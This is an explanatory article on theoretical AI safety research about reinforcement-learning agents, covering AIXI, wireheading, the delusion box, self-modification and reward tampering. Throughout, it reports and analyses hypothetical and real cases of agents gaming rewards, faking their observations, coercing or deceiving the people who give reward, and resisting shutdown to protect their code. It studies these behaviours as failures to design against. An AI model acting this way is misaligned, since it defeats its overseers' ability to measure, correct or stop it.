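# Design proposals for safe general reinforcement-learning agents

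## What kind of agent are the proposals for, and what could go wrong with it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system learns to act by trying to increase its reward signal, a number that measures how well it is doing. Since about 2010 a small group of researchers has asked how to design a very capable system of this kind so that it has no reason to cheat, resist correction or cause damage while pursuing reward. Most of their proposals are mathematical. The researchers define the agent with a formula, work out which actions the agent would choose, and change the formula where it leads to bad ones.

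Much of this work comes from the Australian National University, where Marcus Hutter is based and Tom Everitt wrote his doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Hutter, Everitt, Laurent Orseau, Victoria Krakovna and Jan Leike all worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Nate Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and Stuart Armstrong at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Another group formed around the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Some of the founders still work on the subject. Orseau, Hutter and Shane Legg co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with a chapter on the ideal agent described below.

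### The agent as a formula

At each step, a robot vacuum cleaner that uses reinforcement learning performs an action (drive, turn, suck), receives an observation from its camera and dirt sensor, and receives a reward, say a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the sensor registers less dirt. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far, and learning means finding a policy that collects more reward.

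Textbook reinforcement learning usually simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent sees the full state of its world and that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. It often also assumes, roughly, that no mistake is permanent. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) surveys agents that make none of these assumptions. Such an agent has only its history, a sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… in which each a is an action and each e is a percept, meaning an observation together with a reward. It has to infer the floor, the crumbs and the cat from its percepts.

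The agent needs hypotheses to do that. Each hypothesis, written ν, is a complete candidate environment that assigns a probability to every possible next percept, given a history and an action. The agent gives each hypothesis a weight, and its belief is the weighted mixture of the hypotheses, written ξ. When a percept arrives, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the percept, then divides by the probability the mixture assigned to it. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses with equal weight, that most dirt falls in the kitchen and that most falls in the hall. It looks into the kitchen and sees crumbs, to which the kitchen hypothesis assigned probability 0.9 and the hall hypothesis 0.3. The mixture assigned 0.6, so the kitchen hypothesis's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75 and the hall hypothesis's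 weight falls to 0.25.

What remains is to choose. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, write the quantity that the agent maximises in a form that covers nearly every agent in this literature:

V(π) = E_ξ[ u | do(π) ]

Here π is a policy and V(π) is its value. The utility function u assigns a number to a whole history. E_ξ is the average over possible histories, weighted by their probability under the belief ξ. The condition do(π) means that the agent's actions come from policy π. The "do" comes from the study of causation, where it distinguishes making something happen from observing that it happened. For example, a burglar alarm going off is evidence of a burglar, but not if you set it off yourself.

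For a reinforcement learner, u is the discounted sum of rewards, γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ and so on, where rₖ is the reward at step k and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full amount. If the robot's utility from cleaning the kitchen is 10 when the kitchen hypothesis is true and 2 otherwise, the value of cleaning the kitchen is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. Cleaning the hall, with the two utilities reversed, has a value of 4, so the robot cleans the kitchen.

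However, this calculation doesn't refer to dirt. The utility u is a sum of rewards, so a history in which every reward is 1 scores the maximum whether the floor is spotless or somebody has taped over the sensor. Much of the safety literature consists of attempts to fix this, either by replacing u or by changing how the agent computes the expectation.

### AIXI, and agents with and without a model

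The formula leaves open which environments the agent considers and how much weight each gets at the start. In 2000, Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent that considers every computable environment. Each environment gets a starting weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI then picks the policy with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments with these weights, although AIXI does not do best in every environment. Legg and Hutter built on this to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and AIXI scores highest by their measure.

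No computer can run AIXI, since finding K is uncomputable. AIXI may also explore too little to find the best policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a case found by Leike and Hutter, in which the starting weights make AIXI nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy brings zero reward forever. If that policy yields reasonable reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers the mistake. AIXI also cannot represent itself as part of the world, because it is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable. This is a problem for a theory of agents that might tamper with their own hardware. Much of the safety work therefore adds the agent's components to the environment by hand, which makes it an "embedded agent".

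Nobody can build the ideal Bayesian agent, but Everitt and Hutter argue that more intelligent agents have an incentive to come closer to it, so the ideal should describe very capable agents better than weak ones. They add that real networks update their beliefs imperfectly, and they caution against reading too much into the results. Whether trained neural networks fit the model at all is discussed later. The framework also does not depend on reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a wider class of utility functions over histories, partly because alignment may call for goals that a user can specify.

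AIXI is a model-based agent, which means it learns an explicit model of its environment and uses it to plan. A model-free agent learns only an estimate of how much reward will follow each available action. This takes far less computation, and much of practical reinforcement learning works this way. Until recently, though, every general agent with an optimality proof was model-based. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents the first exception, an agent that predicts its own future return for each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. Kim and Lee prove that it comes arbitrarily close to optimal in the long run, provided that its hypotheses include the true pattern of returns that its own behaviour produces.

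The difference between model-based and model-free agents matters for safety because several proposals require a model. If an agent first simulates a future and then scores it, the designer can replace the scoring rule. A model-free agent learns a single number that combines the forecast and the score, and Everitt and Hutter saw no way to separate them. They also note that the distinction is not sharp, since a network trained only to predict reward may learn some model of the world in the process.

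### Why designers expect trouble

One reason is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward signal is such a measure. An agent trained to play the video game CoastRunners was meant to win a boat race, but it learned to score more by circling in one spot, hitting the same targets and crashing into other boats. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that optimising a stand-in for the true objective can improve the true objective up to a point, after which more optimisation makes it worse. The paper finds that this happens with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and stand-in rewards.

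A better measure is hard to write because human values are specific. Everitt and Hutter take an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in which a single happy experience repeats everywhere until the end of the universe. This future contains a great deal of happiness and no suffering, but most people find it repulsive because it has no variety or growth. Whoever writes the utility function has to think of variety and growth beforehand, along with everything else people value, and nobody has managed to list it all.

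Everitt and Hutter tie these worries to capability with a short inequality. Call the agent's true value the utility that its designers can expect from it, its intelligence the utility that it can expect by its own lights in the real environment, and its misalignment the average gap between the two utility functions over the histories that it actually brings about. With both functions on a common scale,

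true value ≥ intelligence − misalignment.

This inequality puts a lower bound on the true value but no upper bound, so it allows for a misaligned agent that does useful work. In 2018 the two thought that most existing systems were like this, with crude objectives and too little ability to push them to extremes. They also claimed that for highly intelligent agents the true value will fall quickly as misalignment grows, which is plausible but does not follow from the inequality.

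An agent may also have instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it achieve its other goals. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different objectives will share many instrumental goals, including staying switched on, keeping their present goals, improving themselves and acquiring resources. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a precise definition, under which an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises its observed reward.

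An agent can have an incentive to avoid being switched off without being programmed to want to survive. Suppose the vacuum cleaner expects a reward of 1 at every step, with γ at 0.9. If it runs forever, the discounted sum is 9. If its owner switches it off after five steps, the sum is about 3.7. Any policy that keeps the owner away from the switch therefore has a higher value, as long as it sacrifices less than 5.3 in discounted reward. This incentive depends on the sign of the rewards. The framework assigns a reward of zero to every step after the agent's end, and Jarryd Martin and colleagues showed in 2016 that an AIXI-like agent whose rewards all lie between −1 and 0 would prefer its environment to end.

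Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, because an agent uses its intelligence to pursue its goal and has no other standard by which to reject it. If so, a machine would not drop a silly objective just because it was clever. A more serious objection is Eric Drexler's argument that advanced AI need not be an agent with long-term plans and could remain a collection of specialised tools. If he is right, these designs solve an avoidable problem. Bostrom and the essayist Gwern Branwen reply that people will give such tools more general tasks because doing so is so useful. This is a prediction about what competing developers will do, and it does not refute Drexler's claim about what is possible.

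### A map of the early work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) compared the research agendas of MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley and others and found seven recurring clusters of problems. Four of them (security, safe learning, intelligibility and consequences for society) extend well beyond the design of an agent's objective. The proposals in this literature mostly address the other three.

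Value specification is the problem of getting the agent to work towards the right goals. It includes reward gaming, where the agent scores well through a flaw in the reward function, as the boat did, as well as damage to the reward process itself and harmful side effects. Reliability is the problem of making an agent that keeps the goals it was given, even if it can rewrite its own code. Corrigibility concerns whether the agent will cooperate when its designers find they made a mistake. Soares and colleagues listed requirements for this in 2015, with shutdown as the central case.

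Reliability conflicts with corrigibility because an agent that protects its goals from accidents and hackers has the same reason to protect them from its designers. The survey lists three ways to weaken that motive: making the agent indifferent to correction, making it plan as if no correction will come, and leaving it uncertain about its own goal so that a correction gives it useful information.

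### Where the reward comes from

In the same year, Everitt and Hutter instead sorted the problems by where they arise in the process that produces the reward. They drew a causal graph from the agent's action to its reward, and asked whether each point on it could be wrong from the start and whether the agent could alter it.

Suppose first that the designers program the reward function and leave it fixed once the agent is running. Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator that notices a variable in memory whose value perfectly matches its reward. It sets the variable to an enormous number, then encrypts the whole system so that nobody can set it back. A surveillance agent rewarded for low crime could black out its cameras, and a cleverer one might enclose itself in a "delusion box" that feeds it ideal observations. Their real examples are less extreme. In one, an agent playing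 the game Road Runner got itself killed at the end of the first level to avoid the harder second one.

Alternatively, a person can give the reward directly, for example with a remote control. The agent then gains nothing by blacking out its own cameras, because the person doesn't rely on them to judge its behavior. But the agent may be able to coerce or deceive the person. In another imagined case, a household robot takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward falls below the maximum. In a real case, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand so that it only looked to the human judge as if it were holding the object. Everitt and Hutter concluded that having a person give the reward offers more problems than solutions.

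The third arrangement has the agent learn its reward function while in use, from demonstrations, comparisons or other data that people supply. This lets people correct a bad reward function, and the agent can still use an explicit function to score simulated futures. However, it creates a new weakness, because the agent may be able to manipulate the data. For example, an AI that governs a city using residents' online feedback might discover that it can submit feedback itself and approve everything it does. Everitt and Hutter still thought this the most promising of the three arrangements, and they developed complete agent designs for it. They later marked their report as superseded by their 2019 paper with Kumar and Krakovna, which narrows the subject to reward tampering, where the agent raises its measured reward by altering the process that produces it.

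### Removing the incentive

The designs all change the agent's objective, or how the agent computes it, so that covering the sensor brings no gain. The vacuum cleaner's owner could instead bolt the sensor in place and put a cage around the off switch, but that works only until the machine finds a way round the bolts, and a more capable machine will find one sooner. Everitt and colleagues seek designs in which tampering is not an instrumental goal, and claim that these are, as far as tampering goes, "robust to arbitrary increases in agent capability". Better planning makes an agent better at achieving its objective, so it does not lead to tampering if tampering doesn't help achieve that objective.

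The claim is strong but conditional. The proof applies to the designer's causal diagram, which may omit a path that exists in the real machine. An agent with nothing to gain from breaking its sensor may still break it by accident. The argument also assumes that the finished system pursues the objective in its formula, which training alone does not guarantee.

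## Why would a capable agent fake its own reward?

A reward-maximising vacuum cleaner will cover its dirt sensor if it expects more reward from that than from cleaning. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) worked out when this happens and asked whether agents that pursue something other than reward would do the same.

They imagine a device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The world produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result:

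o = d(oᵉ)

At first d leaves the observation unchanged. But each action has two parts. One acts on the world and the other is a new program for the box, so the agent can choose what it will see. The vacuum cleaner might drive its wheels with one part and use the other to make the box report a clean floor, whatever the sensor registers. The agent doesn't know at the start that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider the box's existence as probable as their arguments require.

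The box stands for any way an agent could control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. Older papers call this wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which a rat pushed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the box a precise analogy to that experiment.

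### Four agents and the box

Ring and Orseau's four agents all plan as AIXI does. They differ in the utility they assign to each step and the weight they give to each future step. In the table, h is the history so far and m is a fixed number of steps.

| Agent | Utility u(h) | Future steps that count | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The next m, equally | Yes |
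| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | All, each half as much as the one before | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicts its next observation, otherwise 0 | The next m, equally | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total starting weight of the hypotheses that fit the history | Only the one m steps ahead | Not consistently |

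The reward-seeking agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on P(DB), the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and on r, the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Trying to use the box is worth at least P(DB) × 1 per step, because the agent gets full reward if the box exists and, at worst, nothing if it doesn't. For leaving the box alone, Ring and Orseau use a generous figure: r if the box exists, and the maximum reward of 1 if it doesn't. The value of honest work is then at most

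P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB)) × 1 = 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r).

The agent will use the box once P(DB) exceeds this amount. Collecting the terms gives P(DB) × (2 − r) > 1, or

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work brings an average reward r of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, so the agent must be about 67% confident that the box exists. At an average of 0.9, it must be about 91% confident. A well-rewarded agent therefore holds out longer. But as long as r is below 1, the threshold is below certainty, and an agent that keeps finding evidence of the box will eventually cross it.

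The agent may well start using the box earlier, because the formula gives the latest point at which it will do so. For example, if honest work brings a reward of 0.5 whether or not the box exists, the agent gains by trying the box as soon as it is more than 50% confident.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents software that runs approximations of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. In its wireheading demonstration, an agent searches a grid for a tile that dispenses rewards, but another tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every percept carries a reward of about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it explores normally until the second tile is within six steps, then gives up the search and goes straight there. After that, every action brings the same reward, so it has no reason to do anything useful. Because the agent heads for the tile before ever stepping on it, its model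 must already include what the tile does. The demonstration therefore does not show how an agent would discover such a shortcut.

Agents that learn by trial and error can also fake their own reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments on small trained agents with a bounded reward, which can be satisfied as hunger can. In a grid puzzle called DoorKey, the agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs. When the experimenters added an action that tampers with the reward, the agents solved it in only 2 of 80. Bounding the reward evidently doesn't remove the incentive to tamper with it, and the reward of Ring and Orseau's agent is bounded too.

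The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal faster by faking it. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's goal is a certain sequence of camera images of a clean kitchen. The box can produce these images in three steps, while real cleaning takes ten. Each step of delay halves the utility, so faking is worth more than P(DB) × 2⁻³ and cleaning is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The agent will therefore use the box once P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is just under 1%. If cleaning were as quick as faking, the box would offer no advantage. The agent fails partly because Ring and Orseau define its utility over observations alone, so its goal can only be to see images of a clean kitchen, whether or not the kitchen is clean.

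The real world is complicated, which makes it hard for the prediction-seeking agent to learn. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses by weight, so the agent makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) errors before it settles on an environment q, where ρ(q) is the starting weight of q. An environment with a starting weight of one in a thousand takes about ten errors to learn, and a more complex one takes more. Learning that some kind of box exists takes fewer errors, because all the environments with a box have more weight together than the true one has alone. Once they hold more than half of the remaining weight, the agent programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, and stops observing the real world.

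The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility when an observation contradicts some of its hypotheses, since this makes ρ(h) smaller. The hypotheses that include a box all predict that the box will output whatever its program specifies, so an observation that the agent has written itself contradicts none of them. As long as the agent stays in the box, ρ(h) can't fall below the combined weight of those hypotheses. To find out which of them is true, the agent has to look at the world. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an idealised version that already forecasts its environment correctly, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

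That suggestion runs into difficulty in a world with randomness. Ring and Orseau's agent seeks entropy, meaning input it can't predict, and pure noise supplies plenty of it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts such an agent from working out which environment it is in. An information-seeking agent avoids this by maximising the expected change in its beliefs, because noise that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't change them. Aslanides compared the two types in AIXIjs. In one experiment, the entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring once they found a source of noise. In another, the information-seeking agent explored nearly 99% of a maze in 200 steps, while two entropy-seeking agents explored 87% and 73%, though a planning problem may partly explain the lower figure. By the same reasoning, a delusion box that could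 generate random numbers might hold an entropy-seeking agent's attention indefinitely. Ring and Orseau's argument avoids this possibility because all its programs are deterministic.

### From faked reward to self-preservation

Ring and Orseau compare an agent that has given itself the maximum reward to a drug user. Unlike an addict who has lost interest in everything else, though, the agent may not be harmless, because it only has to falsify the reward and can still reason and receive information about the world. Their second result concerns what it would do with those abilities.

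AIXI is built on the assumption that its environment cannot alter it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, since nothing that happens in the game can overwrite the player. Ring and Orseau drop this assumption by putting the agent's code inside the environment, which can read and change it. An outside computer of unlimited speed runs whatever code is there.

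They then define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at every step at which its code is still the original and 0 at every other step. Their claim is that, in a simple case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like this one. In that case the code can take only two forms, the original and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The argument has three steps:

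1. With the original code, the best policy is to set the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. A lower reward therefore means that the original code is no longer running.
2. With the simpleton's code, the reward is 0. A reward of 1 therefore means that the original code is still running.
3. The reward is 1 at exactly the steps at which the survival agent's utility is 1. The two agents weigh future steps in the same way, so they choose the same actions.

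Once the vacuum cleaner has faked a perfect reading, it gets the full reward at every step its program keeps running, and cleaning adds nothing. Its total reward then depends only on how long the program runs. A vacuum cleaner that earns its reward by cleaning also has a reason to keep its owner away from the switch, but it still has floors to clean, while the deluded one can devote all its intelligence to protecting itself.

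Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" with "arguments", to distinguish them from theorems with proofs, and this one relies heavily on its special conditions. It covers an agent that already knows its environment, though they consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would end up the same. It also requires that the agent lose its reward if it loses its code. If the replacement program kept the box set to 1, the reward would continue and the agent would have no reason to resist. The agent therefore protects its code only when its faked reward depends on that code.

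The result also depends on the value assigned to steps after the agent's end, as does the ordinary incentive to avoid the off switch. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which one action is safe and gives a reward of 1 per step, while another gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the agent each time. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers the safe one of these two policies. If the designer counted each step after the end as 1 instead of 0, the risky policy would be worth 4/3 and the agent would choose it.

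Self-preservation is harder for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, because they have to replace their observations with false ones, which blinds them to threats. A goal-seeking agent might first look for somewhere safe to use the box, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent risks prediction errors whenever it looks out for danger. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to survive to learn, but survival alone doesn't bring it new knowledge, so it keeps investigating the world. But an agent that tries to protect its code may avoid some investigations. A survival agent that becomes convinced enough that an action would delete its program, even for a single step, never tries that action again and so never finds out if it was wrong.

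### Valuing the modelled world

Most people who build a machine want it to do something other than acquire knowledge. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) therefore looked for a way to avoid the delusion box that would work for many kinds of goal. He started from his concern for his own dogs. He couldn't see them, but they were quiet, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He was judging a mental model inferred from his observations, not the observations themselves. So someone who cares about their dogs gains nothing from a convincing film of happy dogs if they know it is a film.

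Hibbard's agent first finds the program q₀ that best explains its history, weighing how well each program fits against how simple it is. It then computes its utility from that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's internal states, which may include things the agent can't see, and the sum runs over all such histories. If a clean floor has a utility of 1 and a dirty floor 0, and the vacuum cleaner's model gives an 80% probability that the floor is clean, the utility is 0.8. Covering the sensor doesn't raise this number if the model includes the cover, because the model then predicts a "clean" reading whether or not the floor is clean.

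In the simpler of Hibbard's two examples, only one switch in the world matters. The switch keeps its position for four steps, then a coin toss sets it again. At each step the agent guesses the next position and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. It can also replace its view of the switch with any value it likes, which gives it a delusion box.

During a training period, the agent learns that the switch differs from its view of the switch. When it turns the box on for a step or two and then off, its view returns to the earlier value, so something other than the view must have stored that value. The agent can then compare two policies. With the box off, it predicts correctly three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. With the box always on, it never sees how the coin landed and averages 0.5. It therefore leaves the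 box off. If Hibbard had instead given it a utility of 1 for matching its own view, it would have turned the box on, made the view agree with every guess and averaged 1.

This comparison only rules out leaving the box on permanently. Once the agent has seen the result of a coin toss, it knows the switch's position for the next three steps and could turn the box on without losing anything. Hibbard acknowledges a related limit, which is that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing by continuing to observe. His design removes the gain from false observations, but the agent has a reason to keep observing only while it is uncertain about something it values.

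The design also needs an accurate model. In his 2013 note, Hibbard concedes this but argues that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But a robot that models floors very well could still have a poor model of what tape does to its sensor, and it could work well until it found some tape. Hibbard's argument is fair for an agent that is wrong about everything, but less convincing for a robot like this.

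Besides an accurate model, the agent needs a way to find the valued thing in it. The designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned its model, and so can't refer to the model's variables by name. Hibbard has the designer supply a specification, which could be a description or a set of images, and the agent matches it to something in the model. In his example the specification is "the environment variable that is observed", and he takes it to match the switch. For real agents he assumes that matching algorithms exist and leaves out the details. If a specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps searching.

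A wrong match could be worse. As long as nobody covers the sensor, a clean floor and a "clean" reading nearly always occur together, and an accurate model contains both. If the matching algorithm attaches the words "clean floor" to the reading, the vacuum cleaner again has a reason to cover the sensor with tape. A better model would not correct this, because the mistake is in the match. Hibbard's two examples therefore show that an agent can avoid the box when it has identified the right variable, but he does not claim to have proved this for a broad class of agents.

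In a later paper, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter prove that an AIXI-like agent has a best policy for any continuous utility function over histories. Continuity means, roughly, that events make less and less difference to the utility the further in the future they are. Without it there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can collect a single payment of 1 − 1/t at a step t of its choice, it always does better by waiting one more step. The framework covers Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents. It can also cover a function like Hibbard's, which likewise assigns a number to a history of actions and observations, if that function is continuous. The theorem doesn't solve the matching problem, because it takes the utility function as given. The designer still has to work out in which histories the floor is clean.

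## Will an agent that can change its own reward function do so?

Besides falsifying its evidence by covering a sensor, an agent might edit its own goal, because its utility function is code that it may be able to reach. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that it would choose not to, because an agent that wants diamonds, for example, expects to end up with more of them if its future self wants them too. Jürgen Schmidhuber had already built the same idea into the Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that may rewrite any part of its own program once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. The machine calculates that utility with its present function, so switching to a function that is easier to satisfy doesn't count as an improvement.

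Both arguments assume an agent that judges the future by its present goal and foresees how a rewrite would change its behaviour. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails. It builds on Orseau and Ring's *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), in which some of the agent's actions determine the program it will run next.

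### Three agents and a rewrite

In the 2016 model, every action has two parts:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁)

The first part, ǎₜ, acts on the world. The second, uₜ₊₁, is the utility function the agent will have at the next step. An agent that doesn't modify itself picks the utility function it already has. In a parallel version of the model, the agent picks its next policy instead. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in either version, because a policy maps the agent's whole history to an action. A robot that learns where crumbs fall is still following the same policy.

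Suppose an agent's utility function gives it 1 point for each diamond it gathers. It can gather 20 diamonds, or it can first rewrite the function to count rocks, which are easier to find, and gather 100 of those. Rewriting takes no time, and future points are not discounted. Whether the agent rewrites the function depends on which function it uses to score the future and which one it expects to guide its later choices.

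| Agent | Function that scores the future | Expected future choices | Gather diamonds | Rewrite first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Those in its present plan | 20 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Those of its present policy | 20 | 20 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Those of the policy it will have by then | 20 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its function, because 100 is more than 20. It wouldn't stop at rocks, because Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can do no better than to install a function that always returns the maximum utility of 1. With γ at 0.9 and the first step at full weight, this is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest value possible. In their example, an agent that is supposed to play chess through a text interface discovers a command there that sets its utility function to "return 1". After that it only has to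 make sure that nobody changes the function back. At worst it becomes a survival agent like the one in Ring and Orseau's argument, but it might instead stop caring whether anyone shuts it down, and the theorem doesn't establish which will happen.

The ignorant agent expects to keep following its present policy, so it predicts that it will gather 20 diamonds whether or not it rewrites its reward function. By the theorem, the two options have exactly the same value to it. If it happens to rewrite the function, it will gather rocks and end up with no diamonds. A designer who thinks of the agent as standing outside its environment will typically build an ignorant agent. But an agent that fully understands self-modification can also plan this way, if its designers have told it to maximise the ignorant value.

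The realistic agent knows that a version of itself that counts rocks will gather rocks. By its present function that future is worth 0, so it refuses to rewrite. The general theorem says that if the agent's first policy π₁ is optimal, then for every history h that it reaches and every later policy πₜ that it installs,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

Here Q₁(h, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after history h, measured by the original utility function. Whatever changes the agent makes to itself, it will act as well by the original utility function as it would have without them.

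The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would choose a worse action after some observation. The agent assigns every observation a probability above zero, so installing the new policy has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the old one. An optimal agent will therefore install only optimal policies, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

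Hibbard had already proved that some optimal policy never self-modifies. This result is weaker than the 2016 theorem, which covers every optimal policy. It holds even for the ignorant agent, which rates modifying itself and not modifying itself equally and so could do either. The 2016 theorem still allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the program run faster, and the designer doesn't have to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function.

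The argument depends on three conditions besides an optimal first policy. First, the agent must foresee how a modification will change its later behaviour (otherwise it is "ignorant"). Second, it must judge the future by its present utility function (otherwise it is "hedonistic"). Third, its utility function and its beliefs about what it will observe must not depend on the modifications themselves. Without this third condition, a realistic agent might have a reason to modify itself. For example, if a visitor read the agent's code and gave 500 diamonds to any machine that wants rocks, the agent would rewrite itself to want rocks so that it would get the diamonds.

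Everitt and colleagues describe the good performance of realistic agents as "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by the same original function that the agent maximises. The contrast with the other two agents is more useful, because a standard reinforcement learner that maximises its reward at each step is hedonistic. The theorem does not cover an agent that leaves its own goal alone but hacks the chess program to report a win. Ruling that out requires a more detailed account of how the reward is produced.

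### Reading incentives from a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, circles for facts or events, and diamonds for what the agent maximises. An arrow shows that one thing affects another, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, give an example with three nodes. A recommender system chooses which posts to show a user. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together affect the number of clicks, which the system maximises:

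posts → opinions → clicks

posts → clicks

An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decision. It can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to what the agent maximises. Opinions meet both conditions, so the system may have an incentive to change them.

Suppose a system chooses posts to maximise clicks. Political posts get 10 clicks from a moderate user and 15 from a polarised one, and they polarise moderate users. Apolitical posts get 12 clicks and leave opinions unchanged. The system will show political posts and get 15 clicks. If the posts had no effect on opinions, political posts would get only 10 clicks and the system would show apolitical ones. So it chooses political posts because of their effect on the user's opinions. This is an instrumental control incentive, which means that the agent would choose its action for its effect on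 one particular node, apart from the action's other effects.

The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks it would have received if the user's opinions had stayed the same. This would remove the arrow from opinions to the reward. Opinions might still change by accident, but the system would gain nothing by changing them. Experiments give the worry some support. In a simulation that Kaddour and colleagues describe, a recommender trained with Q-learning, a common model-free method, learned to polarise users early so that its later posts would do better.

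A path through a node shows only that an incentive is possible. If political posts got 11 clicks from polarised users, the system would have no incentive to polarise anyone. But without a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are, so a designer who doesn't know the numbers can still rule out an incentive by removing arrows.

By contrast, when every path from a node to the utility passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can want better information from that node but has no reason to falsify it. For example, if you look out of the window to decide whether to take an umbrella, you may have a reason to clean the glass but none to paint a sun on it. The view affects how wet you get only through your decision, and a false view would only make that decision worse.

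### Tampering with the reward function

The 2019 paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues uses these diagrams to tell apart an agent that changes its reward function and one that changes the data going into it. (An agent may also tamper with the human feedback that trains a reward function.) In the paper's running example, a robot pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid and receives the reward

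R = Θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_r × (rocks in the goal area).

The parameters start at Θ_d = 1 and Θ_r = −1, so rocks count against the robot. Each parameter has a square on the grid, and the robot can flip the parameter's sign by stepping on that square. With one diamond and three rocks available, the robot gets a reward of 1 per step if it pushes only the diamond into the goal area. If it flips Θ_r to 1 and pushes everything in, it gets 1 + 3 = 4. In the diagram, the robot's action affects its reward by two paths, one through the positions of the objects and one through the parameters. Something similar could happen outside a toy grid. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and an agent could use it to set its own score.

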